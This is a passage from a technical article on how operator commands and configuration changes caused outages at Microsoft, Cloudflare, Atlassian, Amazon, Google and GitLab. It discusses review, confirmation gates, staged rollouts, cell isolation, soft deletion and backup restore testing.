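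The company's standard procedure also required engineers to test changes on an emulator (software that imitates the network) and then in a laboratory, followed by a review documenting both tests and the plan for reversing the change. But staff added the purge command while altering the procedure to fix problems from earlier runs, and nobody repeated the tests. An emulator works out the result of a command instead of looking the command up, so it can reveal an effect that no one has thought to write a rule about. This works only if the emulator imitates the differences between manufacturers' equipment, and Microsoft does not say whether its emulator does.

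Monitoring alerted the on-call engineers within five minutes, but nobody told the engineer in Madrid, who ran the same operation on a second router 33 minutes after the first. This caused a second wave of disruption. The network took about 1 hour and 40 minutes to restore all its connections, and the last effects ended at 12:43 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the first command. A check that blocked the second command while the network was unhealthy would have prevented the second wave, even if nobody understood the cause. Microsoft's planned repairs include showing on-call engineers, in real time, who is changing which devices.

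In the other Cloudflare accident, on 6 February 2025, an employee handling the phishing report about a site stored on R2 disabled the R2 Gateway, which receives all requests to R2, instead of the one storage area in the report. Every operation on R2 failed for 59 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). R2 lost no stored data, but some delivery jobs lost up to 13.6 per cent of the log records waiting for delivery elsewhere in Cloudflare's systems.

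A rule could easily have prevented this, since Cloudflare has no reason to switch off its own production service in response to an abuse report. The company kept development, staging and production in separate accounts, partly to limit the damage from mistakes, but it had not set up its abuse-handling system to recognise its own accounts and block such actions against them. Cloudflare has since added that protection. It is also changing how it creates internal accounts, so that the protection no longer depends on each team labelling its accounts correctly.

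Facebook's audit tool was also a rule check, and a bug in it allowed the 2021 command to run. A check that has never blocked anything may be working or broken, so engineers need to test it by submitting commands it should block.

### What a second reviewer looks at

A second person may notice what the operator has stopped seeing, but that depends on what they examine. In Atlassian's review, colleagues examined the wrong part.

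Because of a misunderstanding, the team that requested the deletion supplied the identifiers of customers' sites instead of the identifiers of the app on each site. The deletion software accepted either kind and deleted whatever the identifier belonged to, without warning whether it was an app or a site. Atlassian's reviewers concentrated on which function the script called and how it called it, both of which were correct, and did not check what the identifiers referred to.

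Two other checks also gave false reassurance. Atlassian tested the script in staging, but the identifiers did not exist there, so the test could not reveal that they were the wrong ones. Engineers then ran it in production on 30 sites, where it removed only the app, because those 30 identifiers dated from before the misunderstanding and were correct. The company then ran the script with a different list. Trial runs of this sort are still good practice, and Atlassian now plans to introduce deletions in stages, beginning with its own sites.

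The main run lasted 23 minutes, during which the script deleted about 38 sites a minute. The first customer complained eight minutes in. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the sites were deleted through a standard workflow. The company opened a major incident 16 minutes after the script finished.

TechRadar (2022) quotes Atlassian's chief technology officer on a further error that the later review does not discuss. The script had one mode that marked data for deletion, for everyday use when staff might want it back, and another that deleted it permanently, for legal compliance. The operators ran it in the wrong mode as well as with the wrong list. A reviewer could have caught either mistake, but only by checking the values passed to the script, not just its code.

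This kind of review need not take long. Every identifier on Atlassian's list was of the wrong kind, so a reviewer who looked up a single one would have found the problem. Mixed lists are harder. If a fraction w of the entries is wrong and a reviewer looks up k entries chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong entry is about

1 − (1 − w)^k

If 5 per cent of the entries are wrong, looking up 20 of them gives a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one error, and looking up five gives a 23 per cent chance. Software can look up every entry, and Atlassian's deletion function could have done so if it had required the caller to state whether the identifiers belonged to apps or sites.

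Adding reviewers helps less than it appears to. If operators submit ten mistaken commands a year and a reviewer catches 70 per cent of them, three get through. If a second reviewer independently catches 70 per cent of those, about one gets through. But if both reviewers read the code and neither reads the list of identifiers, a command with a bad list gets past both of them every time. A second reviewer adds much only with a different task, such as working out from the original request what the command ought to affect and comparing that with the dry run.

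How often review catches bad commands is hard to infer from published incidents, because companies write postmortems about the mistakes that got through. Atlassian's case shows that a reviewed command can still be badly wrong, but not how many other bad commands the same process prevented.

An approval should also apply only to the exact command the reviewer saw, including its inputs. Atlassian changed the list after a successful trial, and Microsoft changed the procedure after earlier runs. In both cases, checks on one version gave people confidence in a different one. A tool can enforce this rule by recording the approved command and blocking anything that differs from it.

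### A change that skipped approval: Amazon's retail site

The most recent of these incidents involved an approval process that someone did not use. Amazon's retail website and app failed for about six hours on 5 March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that shoppers could not check out or see their account information and product prices. Complaints on Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of outages, peaked at about 22,000. An Amazon spokesperson attributed the problem to "a software code deployment" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

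NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on Amazon's internal documents, reported that someone deployed a change to production without going through the company's formal documentation and approval process, and that this led to 6.3 million lost orders. If this is accurate, Amazon had a review process, but its systems let a change with very wide effects bypass it, so the protection depended on operators remembering to use it.

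NDTV also reports that the company responded with a 90-day programme covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers working on these systems must have two people review a change and must use the internal documentation and approval tool. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, described these measures to staff as "controlled friction".

Amazon disputes much of the coverage, mainly its account of AI's role. The internal documents reportedly linked AI tools to some of the recent incidents, and NDTV says Amazon's coding assistant, Q, contributed to a separate disruption on 2 March that lost about 120,000 orders. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times reported that an early version of one document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone removed the reference before staff met to discuss the document.

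In a post responding to the Financial Times, Amazon says that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems allowed the user's error to have a wider impact than it should have. Amazon does not date this incident, though NDTV's account suggests 2 March. It also denies that the outages involved AWS and that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

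Amazon's last denial and NDTV's account could both be true, because the rule that NDTV describes applies to changes on critical systems whether or not the engineer used AI. Amazon's post does not mention the lost orders or the change that reportedly skipped approval, so the claim that matters most for operators rests on internal documents that only journalists have described.

### Where to put the gates

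Every check takes time, and each unnecessary one makes people less attentive to the rest. After its accident, GitLab preferred improving recovery to improving prevention. That is sensible for commands that staff can reverse in a minute, and a tool should simply run them. Checks belong on actions that operators cannot undo or that affect a very large part of the system at once.

The engineer in the earlier example confirmed 40 commands a day, or 200 in a working week. If only 1 per cent of those commands are irreversible or affect a very large part of the system, and the tool asks for confirmation only for these, the engineer will see about two prompts a week. Most mistakes will then reach the system without confirmation, but limits and repairs can handle them.

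Engineers should judge whether an action is reversible by how long the reversal would actually take. Disabling R2 looked easy to undo, but when staff tried to re-enable it 34 minutes later, their internal administration tool was unavailable because it depended on R2. They had to bring in an operations team with deeper access, and R2 recovered 27 minutes after that first attempt. Atlassian could restore one deleted site from its backups, but it had never built a way to restore hundreds. Both actions should have required an extra check before they ran, although neither destroyed data beyond recovery.

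The tool should also decide whether to require a gate based on a command's effect, not its name. Deleting a directory is routine on a staging machine, but the same command destroyed a database on GitLab's primary server. Atlassian's everyday deletion mode left the data recoverable and needed no special approval, while permanent deletion in production should have required approval every time.

After the R2 outage, Cloudflare decided that staff must get approval from a manager or another authorised person before disabling a product in a way the abuse-handling system has not recommended. Recommended actions go ahead as before. This keeps the response to phishing quick and delays only unusual actions, but it relies on the system's recommendations being safe.

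A confirmation prompt should state the specific consequence of the command. "Are you sure?" reads the same whether the command deletes one test file or 883 customer sites. Atlassian's tool could have displayed "Permanently delete 883 customer sites" and required the operator to type "customer sites". An operator who expected to delete an app would have had to type words that contradicted that expectation. Because the wording changes with each command, operators may also be less likely to become habituated to it, although the experiments on warnings varied their appearance, not their description of the consequences.

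To write that message, the tool has to work out what the command will do. For a deletion, it can count and identify the items. For Microsoft's purge command, a prompt based on what staff then believed would have mentioned one router in Madrid, and both the engineer and a reviewer could reasonably have approved it. If a tool cannot work out how much a command will affect, it should treat the command as far-reaching and require a simulation or a trial on isolated equipment. Microsoft limited the engineer's access to a single router, but that router could still affect all the others, so the network's design offered no protection once the command had passed the checks.

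## Dividing a system so that one command reaches only part of it

The purge command in Madrid showed that the number of machines a command names is a poor guide to how much of the service it can disrupt. Operators need a better estimate before deciding how much care to take with a command. Engineers can limit the disruption by dividing the service into cells or by releasing the change in stages.

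### Estimating the blast radius

To estimate how much damage a command could do, an operator starts with its direct targets, then adds whatever depends on them and whatever shares their credentials or configuration. The operator also has to judge how long the damage would continue before anyone noticed.

Suppose an engineer wants to change a setting on 20 of a company's 1,000 servers, the ones that handle logins. These are 2 per cent of the machines, but every program that asks users to log in depends on them, possibly including the tools the engineer would need to reverse the change. The setting may be in a file that 200 other servers also read. If customers stay logged in for a week at a time, few would run into a fault on the first day, and the company might take hours to notice it.

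Many dependants belong to other organisations, and the operator may never have heard of them. When Google Cloud failed on 12 June 2025, GitLab's service for hosting customers' websites went down completely because it relied on Google's storage, according to GitLab's *Incident Review*. The tools for announcing and noticing a failure can be dependants too. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also taken down its status system, according to its incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Some customers got no warning from their monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

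Services that look separate can fail together if they share a component. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that all of its Gemini AI models use. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the filter lost capacity, and customers of every Gemini model on its Vertex AI platform saw more errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. The automatic alert came 17 minutes after the trouble began. The change directly targeted only the filter, but a list of the services that depended on it would have included every model.

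To compare possible accidents, an operator can multiply the share of the service affected by the time until repair. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its outage of 5 December 2025 affected about 28 per cent of its web traffic for about 25 minutes, equivalent to losing all of it for seven minutes. Cells and staged rollouts mainly reduce the share. The time depends on how quickly somebody notices the fault, finds the cause and reverses the change.

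### Dividing the service into cells

If a service consists of 20 equal cells and a command reaches only one, the command can harm at most 5 per cent of users, provided nothing outside that cell depends on it. Small parts are also easier to recover, which is why AWS sped up its work to divide S3's index. In the Google Cloud outage of June 2025, the smaller regions recovered first, and a larger one, in Iowa, took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

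Dividing a system into cells limits the damage from a mistaken command only if operators' tools enforce the divisions. If a single command can target every cell, or one credential gives access to all of them, an operator can still take down the whole service. Tools should therefore accept only one cell per command.

A cell can contain a group of customers instead of a place. Cloudflare's Workers system, which runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's machines, now consists of several independent services for different groups of customers. One handles only customers on the free plan. Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, a progress report from spring 2026, describes how engineers release changes to free customers first and move more slowly with the most critical groups. A faulty change should then affect only a small percentage of free customers before the system detects and automatically reverses it.

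### Releasing a change in stages

A staged rollout limits how many users have a change at any one time. Engineers typically release it to 1 per cent of the service, then to 10, 50 and 100 per cent, waiting after each stage to watch for errors.

The table shows the effect of this with one-hour waits, for a fault that immediately breaks the service for everyone who has the change. Harm is measured in minutes of total outage, so 1 per cent of the service failing for 100 minutes counts as one minute.

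| Fault noticed after | Share with the change by then | Harm so far, staged | Harm so far, released to everyone at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1% | 0.3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 10% | 3.6 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 150 minutes | 50% | 21.6 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 200 minutes | 100% | 56.6 minutes | 200 minutes |

Most of the benefit comes from noticing the fault during the first wait, so the length of that wait and the quality of the monitoring matter more than the exact percentages.

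Cloudflare already released its software in stages before its outages in late 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the plan it drew up after those outages, a new version went first to employees' traffic and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with free users. Each team had to define in advance how the rollout would proceed, which measurements would indicate success or failure, and what to do if it went wrong. If a stage failed, the system automatically began restoring the previous version.

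Some faults pass the early stages because they are rare. Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour and a change makes one request in 100,000 fail. In an hour at the 1 per cent stage, the change handles 10,000 requests, and the chance of a failure is about 10 per cent. At the 10 per cent stage, engineers should expect one failure an hour, which they could easily mistake for an ordinary error. Other faults affect only a certain kind of customer, and a first stage without such customers will look healthy.

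Waiting longer at each stage can expose rare faults, but not faults in code that has not yet run. If a change contains code that runs only when some later event triggers it, every stage can finish without an error, and the whole service will have the fault when the event occurs. If the event happens everywhere at once, the harm is as large as if the change had not been staged.

### Three changes that reached everyone at once

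Google's outage of 12 June 2025 came from a fault in Service Control, a program that Google runs in every region to check whether each request from a customer's software has permission and is within its quota (a limit on use). On 29 May, Google began releasing code for a new feature of the program, region by region. The code mishandled blank values, but it ran only when a policy used the feature, and no policy did during the rollout.

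Two weeks later, at about 10:45 Pacific time, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. The Japanese news report *Google Cloud障害、日本リージョンも影響下に 原因と再発防止策を公開* (サクラダ, 2025) attributes the change to an automated quota update. Each region had its own copy of the policy data, but Google copied changes to all of them within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

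Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. A "red button" they had prepared in advance to switch off the new checks took effect everywhere within 40 minutes. Recovery took longer in Iowa, where so many copies of the program restarted at the same time that they overloaded the database they all needed. Some Google products took longer still. The Japanese report says the whole incident lasted about seven and a half hours, and that existing streams and rented infrastructure kept working.

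Google believes that a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for a few projects at a time, would have revealed the fault in staging. This is plausible only if some test project had a policy that made the code run. Copying the policy data in stages would have been a more direct protection, since the program crashed as soon as it used the data. Google has promised to do both.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a change to database permissions. Its Bot Management product estimates whether each visitor to a website is a person or a program, using a file of traits to consider. A database query rebuilds the file every few minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers gave database users explicit access to some tables they could already reach indirectly. The query did not specify a database, so it began returning duplicate entries.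 The file normally listed about 60 traits. The new one exceeded the limit of 200 in the software that reads it, and the program that carries customers' traffic crashed.

Engineers were releasing the permission change gradually, one part of the database system at a time. This did not protect the network, because the file built from the database went to all machines, whichever part had produced it. The gradual release also made the fault harder to find. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered. Staff suspected an attack, and became more suspicious when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to fail too.

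Cloudflare (2025) states that the outage stopped most of its core traffic, but gives no percentage. The start time is 11:20 in the report's text and 11:28 in its timeline. By 14:30, engineers had replaced the file with an older one and traffic was largely normal. All systems had recovered by 17:06. In its later plan, the company gives the outage's length as about two hours and ten minutes without specifying which period this covers.

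On 5 December Cloudflare was protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, widely used software for building websites. Its engineers were gradually releasing a change that let its firewall inspect larger requests. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they switched it off using a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had been in the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software for years. Websites on that version that used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules returned only errors. Alerts led staff to declare an incident three minutes after the tool was switched off, and they had reversed the change by 09:12, 25 minutes after it went out.

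| Outage | What engineers released gradually | What reached everyone at once | Duration | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | New code for checking quotas | A policy with blank fields | Switch-off complete within 40 minutes; up to about 2 hours 40 minutes in Iowa | All regions; Google gives no percentage |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A change to database permissions | An oversized file for detecting bots | About 3 hours until most traffic recovered | Most core traffic; Cloudflare gives no percentage |
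| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | A larger limit on the requests the firewall inspects | An order to switch off a testing tool | About 25 minutes | About 28% of web traffic |

In each case, engineers were careful with the part of the change that looked risky, but data or a setting went out separately without a staged rollout. The people who switched off the testing tool followed a standard procedure that Cloudflare had used successfully in earlier incidents but had never applied to that type of rule.

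A short wait would probably have contained all three faults. Staff or automatic tests noticed each one within about three minutes of the first errors, so five minutes at 1 per cent should have been enough if the same signals had been visible at that scale. For the December fault, the first stage would have had to include customers with both the older software and the standard rules, the only ones affected.

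### What Cloudflare has changed since

In its December 2025 plan, Cloudflare prioritized putting settings through the same stages as software over other work. It also committed to reviewing how each system handles bad input and to giving staff quicker access during emergencies. The target was the end of March 2026.

At the time of the outage of 20 February 2026, changes to customers' address settings still reached Cloudflare's network immediately. Tuber and Trumic acknowledge that the system for releasing these changes in stages and quickly restoring an earlier state was not yet in production. The faulty clean-up task was part of the programme. Replacing a risky manual step with automation can therefore let a fault affect more of the system if the automation goes live before the limits on it are in place.

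Cloudflare announced in spring 2026 that it had finished the work, slightly later than planned. Snapstone, a new component, groups settings changes into packages, releases them gradually while monitoring the network, and reverses the release if something goes wrong. Teams can use it for a data file like the one in November or a switch like the one in December. If a program now receives a file it cannot read, it should keep using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls "failing stale".

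When no earlier file is available, engineers must choose between letting traffic through without the check and blocking it. Cloudflare chose to let traffic through when it made this decision for its bot detector, which scores visitors. That is reasonable because a few hours of unwanted bots do less harm than an outage, but a check on who may log in to a bank should usually block people when it fails.

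Cloudflare says the November fault would now affect at most a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. The design supports this claim, but it is the company's own judgement about a past fault. Cloudflare also says it releases settings gradually "in most cases", so some changes still reach the whole network at once. It had applied the division into customer groups to Workers and was still extending it to other systems.

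A firewall rule that arrives late also does harm when a customer is trying to block an attacker. On 25 November 2026, according to APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare incident* (2026), Cloudflare warned that some customers' firewall changes were taking longer than usual to reach its network. It rated the impact as minor and gave no cause, so the delay is not evidence against staged rollouts.

### Security rules that cannot wait

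Cloudflare deliberately released changes fast. It updated its bot detector every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly, and it made the December change because attackers could already exploit the flaw in React. Limiting a change to 1 per cent of customers at first would have left the other 99 per cent without the new protection during that time.

Shorter waits resolve much of this conflict. Three waits of five minutes would delay a change for the last customers by 15 minutes, which is acceptable for most security rules. The waits would be harder to use for Cloudflare's bot file, because a new version appears every five minutes and several versions would be moving through the stages at once. Engineers would have to build the file less often or monitor each version separately. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

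An emergency switch is harder to slow down because it has to act widely and quickly to be useful. Google used its red button to end its June outage, but Cloudflare's switch for disabling faulty rules triggered its December outage. Engineers can reduce the danger by testing such a switch in advance on every type of rule it might have to disable.

### Spare capacity and harder operations

Dividing a service also costs money. If one of n equal cells fails and the others have to take over its work, each can normally use no more than

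(n − 1) / n

of its capacity. With three cells, each must leave a third of its capacity idle, but with ten cells a tenth is enough. Small cells have a separate disadvantage, because random variation in demand is proportionally larger in a small group. If a service averages 10,000 simultaneous requests that arrive independently, the number typically varies by about 100, or 1 per cent. A cell averaging 100 requests typically varies by about 10, or 10 per cent, and needs a larger margin for it.

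A company doesn't need spare capacity for a failed cell's users if it leaves them without service until the cell recovers. That may be the right choice after a bad command, because moving the users elsewhere could spread the fault if their data or requests triggered it.

More cells also mean more work. In one week in spring 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of its Workers system, often with several moving through the customer groups at the same time. When releases overlap, engineers investigating an error have to know which version each group is running. In the November outage, customers on the newer traffic software saw error pages. On the older software, the bot detector gave every visitor the same score, so customers who blocked visitors based on that score turned away real people. The same fault caused both problems, but neither pointed directly to the file.

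### When shared systems reconnect the cells

A failure can spread between cells through any system they share. Each Google region had its own Service Control and policy data, but the system that copied the data connected them. Facebook's data centres were in different places but relied on one backbone. A control plane that configures every cell is a common example, since one bad instruction to it can reach them all.

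Google's failure in London on 20 October 2026 shows how such connections can stay hidden. The region has three zones, groups of facilities that should be able to fail independently. A fault in an underground cable cut power to one zone, and its generators did not start because engineers had misconfigured the controller that should have started them. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours.

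No operator command caused this Google outage, but it shows how the loss of one zone can affect others. The main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes, and customers in the two zones that still had power also had trouble. Google gives two causes for the trouble in those zones. Work from the failed zone moved to them all at once and used up their capacity, so some customers who had planned to switch zones could not. Control planes serving the whole region also kept calling components in the failed zone and waiting for answers. For one database product, the signal to switch to a backup in another zone arrived up to 95 minutes late.

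Google had designed its regional services to survive the loss of a zone, and it describes the failures outside the zone as unexpected. Diagrams of a system may omit the connections that let such failures spread, so engineers need to test the cells by switching one off completely, ideally at a quiet time and with a way to turn it back on. Google plans to expand its own tests of complete power loss. An equivalent test for operator commands is to send a harmless but invalid setting to one cell and check that no other cell receives it.

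## Making deletion reversible: the GitLab database loss of 2017

In January 2017 GitLab.com kept every user's issues, comments and account details in a single database, so one mistake could affect all of them. A second server kept a copy in case the first one failed. After an engineer emptied the database directory on the wrong server, GitLab could recover only by finding another copy, and most of the copies it thought it had were missing.

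### From a spam attack to the wrong server

GitLab.com's data was stored in PostgreSQL, an open-source database program. The primary server handled every change and recorded it in a log. The secondary read the log and made the same changes to its own copy, a process called replication. The primary keeps each part of the log only for a limited time. If the secondary falls so far behind that it needs a part the primary has already deleted, it cannot catch up, and engineers have to copy the whole database to it again. An archive of old log files prevents this, but GitLab did not keep one.

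On 31 January an engineer was preparing to test a way of spreading the database's work over several servers. GitLab normally copied its production database to staging at 01:00 UTC, but the engineer wanted more recent data and made an extra copy at about 17:20.

By about 19:00 the database was under heavy load, and many users could not post comments. GitLab blamed spammers and a background job that was deleting a GitLab employee's account and data. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and staff had accidentally scheduled the employee's account for removal. In GitLab's *Removal of users by spam should not hard delete*, the employee writes that the account that made the report was only ten minutes old.

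The load slowed replication so much that by about 23:00 the primary had deleted log files the secondary still needed. An engineer emptied the secondary's data directory and started pg_basebackup, PostgreSQL's tool for copying a whole database to another server. At first it printed nothing useful, but after a few attempts it reported that the primary had too few replication connections available, so the engineers raised the limit from 3 to 32. PostgreSQL would not restart until they also cut the maximum number of ordinary connections from 8,000 to 2,000, although 8,000 had worked for almost a year. pg_basebackup then started without an error but still printed nothing.

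This silence was normal, because the primary writes recent changes from memory to disk before sending any data, slowly enough to avoid overloading the disks. Simon Riggs, a PostgreSQL developer, writes in EDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017) that this typically takes about four minutes with default settings. One GitLab engineer knew about the wait but was not there that evening, and neither GitLab's runbooks (written instructions for operators) nor PostgreSQL's documentation explained it clearly. Less than four weeks later, PostgreSQL adopted a change by Banck (2017), *Clarify the role of checkpoint at the beginning of base backups*, that makes the tool announce this step when the operator asks for detailed output. GitLab's engineers had asked for it, so they would have seen the message.

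An engineer guessed that earlier replication attempts had left files in the secondary's directory that were blocking the tool. The engineer decided to delete the directory but ran the command on the primary, and stopped the deletion at 23:27 UTC, when about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained. GitLab (2017) wrote in a notice published during the recovery that the engineer had planned to stop for the night at about 23:00 local time but stayed because of the replication problem.

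### What was left to recover from

The engineers had emptied the secondary on purpose and the primary by accident, so they had to look for backups.

| Method | What it should have provided | What the engineers found |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | A nearly current copy on the secondary | An empty directory, because they were rebuilding it |
| Daily export of the database, uploaded to S3 | A copy less than a day old | An empty storage area |
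| Azure disk snapshots (copies of a whole disk at one moment) | A daily copy | GitLab had never switched them on for its database servers |
| Snapshots made to refresh staging | Fresh data for tests, not recovery | One copy almost 24 hours old and one about six hours old |

The daily export stopped with an error because it used the PostgreSQL 9.2 export tool on a 9.6 database. GitLab's software package supported both versions and chose between them by looking at the database files on the machine. The export ran on an application server, which had no database files, so the package defaulted to 9.2.

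The server emailed a warning about each failure, but nobody saw the warnings because GitLab had not set up email authentication for them and the receiving mail system rejected them. GitLab's notice suggests that an automatic clean-up may also have removed the older backups. If so, the clean-up kept deleting good copies while the export added no new ones. A clean-up rule should keep the newest backup that works, however old it is.

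GitLab had left the Azure snapshots off because it assumed its other backup methods were sufficient. Restoring a snapshot to a server in a different storage account could also be very slow, and one such restore had taken more than a week.

That left the engineer's extra copy from 17:20. Without it, GitLab would have had to use the previous night's snapshot, losing about 22 hours of changes instead of six. If users had created projects at a steady rate, the loss would have been about 18,000 projects instead of 5,000.

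The engineers could easily have kept a newer copy. At about 22:00 the secondary was only about 4 GB behind the primary, so if they had renamed its data directory instead of emptying it, they would probably have lost only an hour or two of changes. They would have needed enough disk space for both the old copy and the new one. Renaming would also have protected the primary, because the mistaken command would have stopped the database but left its files intact.

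### Six hours of data and eighteen hours of work

Engineers measure a recovery by its data loss, which is the time between the last good copy and the accident, and its recovery time, which is how long the service takes to return. Companies set targets for both, known as the recovery point objective and the recovery time objective. GitLab lost about six hours of data and took about 18 hours to recover.

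GitLab's postmortem gives two end times for the period of lost data, midnight and 23:30, which make it 6 hours 40 minutes or 6 hours 10 minutes long. The notice from the day after the accident gives 23:25. The earlier end times are more plausible, because the engineer had already destroyed most of the database by 23:27.

GitLab stored its Git repositories (the projects' code and its history) and wikis separately from its database, so they survived. Staff later used the repositories to recreate projects whose database records were lost, although without their issues or merge requests (proposals to change the code). The estimated 5,000 lost projects were therefore missing their database records but still had their code.

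Recovery was slow because staging used cheap disks that Azure limited to about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, 300 GB takes about 11 hours to copy. GitLab says the copying took around 18 hours, but according to its notes the copying started at about 01:00 and the database was ready at 17:00, so 16 hours is more accurate.

Staging had no webhooks because GitLab removed them from every copy, so the engineers built a second database from the same snapshot, skipped the removal step and copied the webhooks across. They also added 100,000 to the counters that number new records so that a new issue would not receive the same internal number as a lost one. The service was back soon after 18:00.

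Engineers can estimate both quantities before an accident. If a system makes a backup every T hours and the last k backups have failed without anyone noticing, the data loss can be as much as

(k + 1) × T

With daily backups that all work, the worst case is 24 hours. If the last three have failed, it is 96 hours.

The time to restore is roughly

S / v + L / a

where S is the size of the backup, v the speed of copying it, L the amount of log recorded since the backup, and a the speed at which the database can replay that log. S and L both grow with the service, so an old measurement can be badly wrong. According to GitLab's *PostgreSQL Backups*, the database was about 14 TiB in September 2021, roughly 50 times its size in 2017. At the 1.5 to 2 TiB an hour that GitLab expects from its current tool, copying the backup alone would take seven to nine hours. On the staging disks of 2017 it would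 have taken more than three weeks.

### A procedure for reversible deletion

The employee whose account GitLab had wrongly scheduled for removal proposed a soft delete, which hides data from the user at once but destroys it later. The database would record the time of each deletion, and a regular job would destroy anything hidden for more than about 48 hours. Until then, staff could restore the data by removing the recorded time. The employee also wanted the database to record spam as the reason, because the deletions had looked like the employee's own and colleagues had assumed they were deliberate.

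The waiting period should be longer than the time people take to notice a loss. For a project that its owners open once a month, 48 hours is too short. GitLab lengthened its own period from seven days to 30 on 10 July 2025. The main drawback of a longer period is the storage it requires. A company that deletes 50 GB a day and waits 30 days has to store an extra 1,500 GB. A smaller problem is that a hidden project still occupies its address. GitLab (2025) planned to rename deleted projects automatically so that users could reuse the address immediately.

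Soft delete works only for deletions made through the software that provides it. GitLab's engineer was deleting files directly on the database machine, so recording deletion times inside the database would not have helped. Deletions at that level need their own waiting period, which an operator can create, for example, by renaming a directory and removing it a week later.

Backups should have separate credentials from the database they protect. If the credential that can delete the database can also delete the backups, one mistaken command or stolen password can destroy both, as happened at PocketOS (see the section on AI agents). Production servers need permission to add backups but not to delete them. A different credential, which nobody uses for daily work, should control deletion and how long backups are kept.

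GitLab's production servers send their backups to one shared storage area at Google, where an automatic rule deletes them after 90 days. GitLab's runbook does not list which credentials can delete the backups sooner or change the rule. After the 2017 outage, GitLab sent copies to both Amazon and Azure, so a company that did not host its servers held one copy. Google now hosts both the service and the backups. The same credentials do not necessarily control both, but sharing a host makes separate permissions more important.

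Alerts should report missing backups as well as failed ones. GitLab's staff learned of backup errors by email, so an undelivered email looked the same as a successful backup. A safer system sends a message after every successful backup and alerts someone when the message does not arrive. GitLab now uses an outside service called Dead Man's Snitch in this way for its restore tests. The service pages an engineer if the test job misses a set number of check-ins.

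Marco Arment, who makes the podcast app Overcast, describes a simpler method in *db backup testing* (2017). A cheap server restores his latest backup every day and emails him figures from it, such as the number of users and when the newest one signed up. He reads the report daily, so he expects to notice if it stops. This suits a small service, but on a large team each person may assume that someone else is reading the emails.

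Backups need restore tests because a backup can exist and still be useless. GitLab's notice mentions backup files only a few bytes in size, which would have passed a check that a file was present. A good test restores the data to a new server, runs queries on it and records how long the process took. GitLab tests its main database twice a day. One test checks the new copy after the daily backup finishes. The other starts just after the next backup begins, when the previous copy is a day old, so it also checks nearly a full day of archived log.

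Testing a restore can itself destroy data. In March 2019 an engineer at the University of Cambridge, which runs its own copy of GitLab's software, was testing a restore process. A programming error had changed the default target from the test system to production, so the restore overwrote production with an old backup. The university's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019) puts the loss from production at almost 22 hours of changes.

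The university had a backup from about ten minutes before the end of the lost period, but for about an hour staff could not tell whether it came from before or after the accident. By then users had probably started restoring their projects, and another restore would have overwritten that work. The team put the newer backup on a parallel site so users could copy their data back by hand. The team later removed the default target and made operators type the name of the system they were restoring. Running tests where no production credentials are available would be even safer.

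The last part of the procedure is a named owner. GitLab concluded that nobody had tested its backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. Each failure had its own technical cause, but someone required to report a successful restore every month would have found the empty storage area within a month.

### What became of GitLab's repairs

GitLab promised a long list of repairs in its postmortem, and its *Listing all issues related to Jan 31st outage to track their progress* shows that it soon completed many of them. The company assigned an owner for data durability, began continuously copying the database log to outside storage, and took production snapshots hourly instead of daily. The list marks monitoring for the new backups as done, but a note under that entry says the monitoring was not yet available.

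While automated restore tests were still unfinished, GitLab staff ran manual ones on what they called Backup Appreciation Days. GitLab's *Backup Appreciation Day 2017-08-03* (2017) lists the restores to test on 3 August, and its *Backup Appreciation Day 2017-08-31* (2017) lists those for 31 August. The later automation is a clear improvement because it does not depend on anyone finding a free day.

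GitLab also set up a delayed replica, a copy of the database that applies each change eight hours late. An ordinary replica would have helped in January 2017, because deleting files on one machine does not affect another, but it copies deletions made through the database almost immediately. A delayed replica keeps those records for another eight hours, so they can be recovered if someone notices the deletion in that time.

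In October 2018 a user accidentally deleted a label from GitLab's main project, along with its links to issues and merge requests. GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) describes the repair. Engineers paused the delayed replica before it applied the deletion, then let it catch up to just before that point. They exported the label and its links and added them to the live database, so users kept everything they had done since. The repair took 90 minutes, while fetching the full backup alone, about 2 TB at the time, would have taken about five hours.

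Restoring a deleted project remained much harder. GitLab's *Deleted Project Restoration* now instructs engineers to refuse such requests unless GitLab caused the loss or an infrastructure manager becomes involved. A successful restore takes four to six days of effort, with no guarantee of full recovery.

| Case | Data loss | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted database, January 2017 | About 6 hours of changes | About 18 hours |
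| Deleted label, October 2018 | None reported | 90 minutes |
| Loss of one Google Cloud zone, 2024 estimate for the database | At most 5 minutes | 1.5 hours |
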